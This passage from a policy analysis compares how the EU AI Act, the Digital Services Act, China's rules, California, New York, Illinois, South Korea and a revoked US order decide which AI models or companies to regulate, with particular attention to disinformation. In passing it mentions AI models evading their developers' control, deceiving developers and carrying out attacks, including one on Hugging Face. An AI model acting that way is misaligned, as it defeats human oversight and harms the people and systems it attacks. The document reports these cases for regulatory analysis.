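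The Commission now has the legal power to enforce compliance, so enforcement depends on its willingness and its staff. In June, the AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If the Code's safety chapter covers 5 to 15 providers, as its drafters expected, the unit has roughly three to eight people for each. The Office has since added 38 staff, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, but not all of them will work on safety.

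A few dozen specialists cannot repeat all of every provider's tests, but they could examine one claim closely. For instance, the AI Office could choose a model whose provider had judged the risk of manipulation acceptable, run its own experiment with voters in two or three EU countries, and compare the results with the Model Report. If they differed widely, the Office would have grounds to doubt the provider's other claims. Either way, other providers would know that the Office might check their figures next.

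## What triggers do other laws use?

Few laws other than the AI Act both single out the most capable models and cover disinformation. Among those that cover disinformation, the EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to services with large audiences, and China's rules apply to services that can influence public opinion. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea single out the most capable models by training compute, with a threshold ten times the AI Act's. The three American states' laws address mass casualties and property damage, not elections.

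### The Digital Services Act: 45 million users

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates online services, not the models behind them. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies publish their user numbers, and the Commission designates services that reach the threshold. The Commission does not have to show that a service is dangerous or uses advanced technology.

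A designated company must assess systemic risks every year and reduce them. The law lists four groups of risk in Article 34 but does not define "systemic risk". One group covers negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security", as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The others concern illegal content, fundamental rights, and health and well-being, including the protection of minors. Disinformation can therefore count as a systemic risk even when it is legal. Hacker and colleagues point out that, unlike the AI Act, the law does not also require the risk to have an impact on the Union market.

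The recitals of the Digital Services Act give little guidance on elections. Hacker and colleagues attribute this to disagreement among member states about platforms' responsibility for political speech. The European Commission later advised platforms on reducing election risks in its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024).

The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's 31 August 2026 announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The law has no category for chatbots, so the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission called ChatGPT "a hybrid service" because it can search the web as well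 as respond to prompts.

OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. The company will need a yearly outside audit and a public archive of its adverts, and faces fines of up to 6% of global turnover if it breaks the rules, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). The Commission can withdraw the designation if the service stays below the threshold for a year.

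It is unclear whether these duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. This matters for disinformation because most of the persuasion experiments tested conversation rather than search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as one of the service's "related systems", which Article 34 includes in the risk assessment. But they also mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. If the rules exclude the chat function, OpenAI must assess whether search results could mislead voters, but it might not have to assess whether conversations with the model could dissuade them from voting.

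Designation also gives outside researchers a right to data. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, while other researchers can use data publicly accessible on the interface. Researchers could use this access to examine how often ChatGPT cites the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" sites in its answers about an election.

A trigger based on a service's reach suits disinformation, but it applies late because the service must already have its audience and then has four months to comply. It also does not cover the developer of a small model that an operator uses to write posts for other websites.

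Some services will be subject to both EU laws. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a provider that builds a model into a very large platform or search engine can presume that it meets the corresponding AI Act duties if it manages risk under the Digital Services Act. The presumption does not apply to significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that this arrangement works only if the company considers the model and platform together. A false answer that affects one tester during a test of the model may affect millions of people when it appears at the top of a search page.

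### China: influence as the trigger

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The article sets no threshold for compute, revenue or users.

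The phrase comes from older internet rules. Regulations from 2018 apply it to forums, blogs, chat groups, live-streaming and similar services, and to any other service that gives the public a way to express opinions or can mobilise people to take a particular action. A company must assess such a service when launching it, and again if new technology or rapid growth in users significantly changes the service's influence. The assessment covers how the company verifies users' identities, keeps records, stops illegal content and assists the authorities.

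*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, adds numerical tests for generative AI. A model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The second test limits excessive refusals, which the EU's Code of Practice does not do.

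China's trigger addresses influence more directly than those in the other laws, but it does not distinguish deception from honest persuasion. The Interim Measures prohibit false and harmful information, and also content that incites subversion of state power. A chatbot that accurately told people when and where a protest was taking place could help mobilise them, so the trigger would cover it as readily as one that spread a false rumour. A democracy that copied this trigger without defining the harm more narrowly would give its government considerable power over political speech.

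### California: compute, revenue and catastrophe

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

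The law then defines the danger these companies must manage. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
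- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a person did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evades the control of its developer or user

Political disinformation does not fit any of these. Lying to voters is not one of the listed crimes, and a person usually directs the campaign. The closest listed crime is theft by false pretences, which would cover a model that independently defrauded people of more than $1 billion. A false story that caused a stock market crash would not count by itself, because the law excludes losses in the value of shares.

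Security harms count only if they are very large. An autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of equipment would qualify, but one that shut down a hospital's computers for three days probably would not, unless more than 50 people died or were seriously injured as a result. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. The AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so a European provider would have to consider the hospital case too.

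Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they use and how they involve outside evaluators. As in the EU, they set their own capability thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic information about the model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports.

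Both groups must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified on that ground. A model's deception of its developer can count only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

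California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek it, and only from large developers. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the AI Act's maximum of 3% would be $300 million. California's law may have more effect through publicity, since companies must follow the frameworks they publish.

From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training whether the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check. The legislature would still have to pass any change. The AI Act, by contrast, has no fixed timetable for reviewing its threshold.

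### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set two thresholds for models: more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. The final version adopts the coverage of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

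New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the other two laws but requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date for audits as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

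The audits could reduce dependence on companies' own claims, which critics see as a problem with EU enforcement. An auditor might find, for instance, that a company skipped a cyber test its framework required. The California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*, describes amendments that would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law does not include this requirement.

New York's and Illinois's laws cover the same kinds of harm as California's, and none of the three covers covert election campaigns. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes all three laws as focused narrowly on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts New York's law with the many state AI laws about bias or consumer deception.

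### Why do the states leave out disinformation?

California's legislators listed hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in the law's opening findings, but did not explain why they left out disinformation. The most important reason is probably that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours and found no general exception for false statements.

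California had already lost cases over laws that dealt more directly with disinformation. One law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as disinformation and hate speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that those requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they compelled companies to express views on controversial subjects. A duty to publish an assessment of a model's political persuasiveness would have invited a similar challenge. In August 2025, a month before SB 53 became law, a federal judge also struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes.

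The First Amendment may not rule out every such law. A state could perhaps require a confidential report on how easily a model can run thousands of fake accounts, since that report would concern conduct more than opinions. But a legislator who wanted a law to survive in court had good reason to leave disinformation out.

Deaths and property damage are also easier to count than votes changed by disinformation. Politics favoured a narrow bill too. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and some industry groups still opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it further. Adding political speech would have given those groups another argument against the bill.

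### South Korea and the revoked federal order

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties to AI systems above a compute threshold that the government sets by decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and also includes criteria for how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. The government can change a decree faster than parliament can amend a law, which is useful when a threshold becomes outdated quickly. Under Article 32, operators must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a process for responding to safety incidents.

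The Korean law does not specifically list disinformation as a reason for these duties. It deals with deceptive content mainly through a separate duty that applies regardless of compute, which is to label deepfakes and other AI-generated material. An operator that ignores a government order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too little to deter a company that can afford to train such a system.

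The United States had a federal trigger for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by whether it performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

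There were no agreed tests for those abilities, so the order used training compute in the meantime. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold was a simple way to cover specialised models like ESM3. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Congress has not replaced it with a law. Voters' concerns about AI and data centres contributed to the Democrats' victory in November 2026, but the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November mentions European hopes of discussing global rules with the new Congress, but no federal bill. California and Illinois have prepared for a federal law. California can accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*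 describes a similar process there that also covers risk reduction and audits.

### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | Who it covers | Does disinformation count? | Do security harms count? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (EU) | 45 million monthly EU users | Online platforms and search engines | Yes, if it could affect elections, public debate or another listed interest | Yes, public security | Yearly risk assessment and audit; fines up to 6% of turnover |
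| Interim Measures (China) | Ability to influence or mobilise the public | Providers of public generative AI services | Yes, along with some accurate content | Yes, mainly through content rules | Security assessment and filing; authorities can suspend the service |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers | No | Yes, above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Published framework and incident reports; penalties up to $1 million |
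| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | Similar to California's | Mainly large frontier developers | No | Yes, catastrophic harm | Similar duties, with reports within 72 hours; penalties up to $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois), from 2027 | Similar to California's | Mainly large frontier developers | No | Yes, catastrophic harm | Similar duties, with yearly audits from 2028; penalties up to $3 million |
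| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | 10^26 FLOP, with other criteria | Operators of advanced AI systems | Not specifically | Yes, through risks to life and safety | Risk management; fines up to 30 million won |
| Executive Order 14110 (US), revoked | Dangerous capabilities, with 10^26 operations as an interim test | Developers of dual-use models | Not among its examples | Yes | Reports to the federal government |

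### One invented model under every law

Suppose a company has trained a chatbot model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company has $600 million in yearly revenue, and the chatbot has 50 million monthly users in the EU. Tests show that the model is very persuasive but weak at cyberattacks.

| Law | Does it catch the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes, by presumption | Its compute is three times the threshold |
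| Digital Services Act | Only if the chatbot counts as a search engine or platform with enough users | The 50 million may include people who never use its search function |
| China's Interim Measures | Not unless the company offers it to the public in mainland China | European users are irrelevant |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Its compute is 30% of the threshold, so revenue does not matter |
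| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Not under its compute-based safety duties | Its compute is below 10^26 FLOP |
| Executive Order 14110 | No, even before its revocation | Its compute was below the reporting threshold |

Whether the chatbot meets the Digital Services Act's threshold depends on how people use it. If the Commission counts only people who use the search function, as OpenAI did in its figures, at least 45 million of the chatbot's 50 million users, or 90%, would have to use that function for the chatbot to meet the threshold. A chatbot that could not search the web would probably not qualify as a search engine.

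Under the AI Act, the company could try to rebut the presumption. By late 2026, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP might be well behind the most advanced ones, and the company could submit general benchmark results to show this. If the Commission agreed, none of these laws would require the company to test the model's persuasiveness before releasing it in Europe or America.

If the model were instead excellent at cyberattacks but unpersuasive, the results in the table would be the same. Compute and user numbers do not depend on which dangerous ability a model has, and China's trigger depends on the kind of service. The model's abilities would matter later, when the company decided which risks to test for, or if the Commission considered them in a rebuttal.

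If the company instead trained the original, persuasive model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, the three American states would treat the model as a frontier model and the company, because of its revenue, as a large developer. The company would have to publish a framework and assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It could meet these requirements without ever testing persuasion, the model's most dangerous ability.

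### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would apply the duties to large AI developers based on characteristics of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, rather than the properties of a single model. They argue that compute thresholds quickly become outdated and that many risks depend on how a company behaves, including how it protects its models and uses them internally. The approach resembles banking regulation, in which supervisors list firms.

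A company-based law could cover development from the start, so its duties would apply whether a model was on sale or still in testing. That distinction complicates any EU case over the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The duties would also cover a model that became more persuasive after a small update, or a distilled model with little training compute of its own.

California has adopted part of this idea. Its revenue test determines which companies have the heavier duties, and large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But these rules apply only to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

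The main objection to company-based triggers is that a small company can build a dangerous model. EvolutionaryScale, the developer of ESM3, would probably be too small to be covered by a law aimed at the largest AI developers. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need additional legislation. A law could keep a separate trigger for specialised models, as the revoked federal order did with biological data, but it would then no longer be purely company-based.

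A revenue threshold is easy to check but can miss a well-funded start-up that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, an AI company founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a product. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a company, but accountants would have to decide which salaries and chips counted as AI research. A company might also move its research into a separate firm. SB 53 limits this kind of avoidance by including affiliates' revenue, and a spending test could include affiliates' spending.

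A company test can also cover too many companies. A large retailer that spent heavily on AI to forecast demand might have the same duties as a developer of frontier models, although its software could neither persuade voters nor attack a network. Legislators could avoid this by also requiring a minimum amount of compute per model, but that would bring back the weaknesses of a compute threshold.

A law that covered every AI developer with more than $500 million in revenue would include the invented company above, which has $600 million, regardless of its model's compute. But if that law kept California's definition of catastrophic risk, the company would still have no duty to find out how easily its chatbot could mislead voters.
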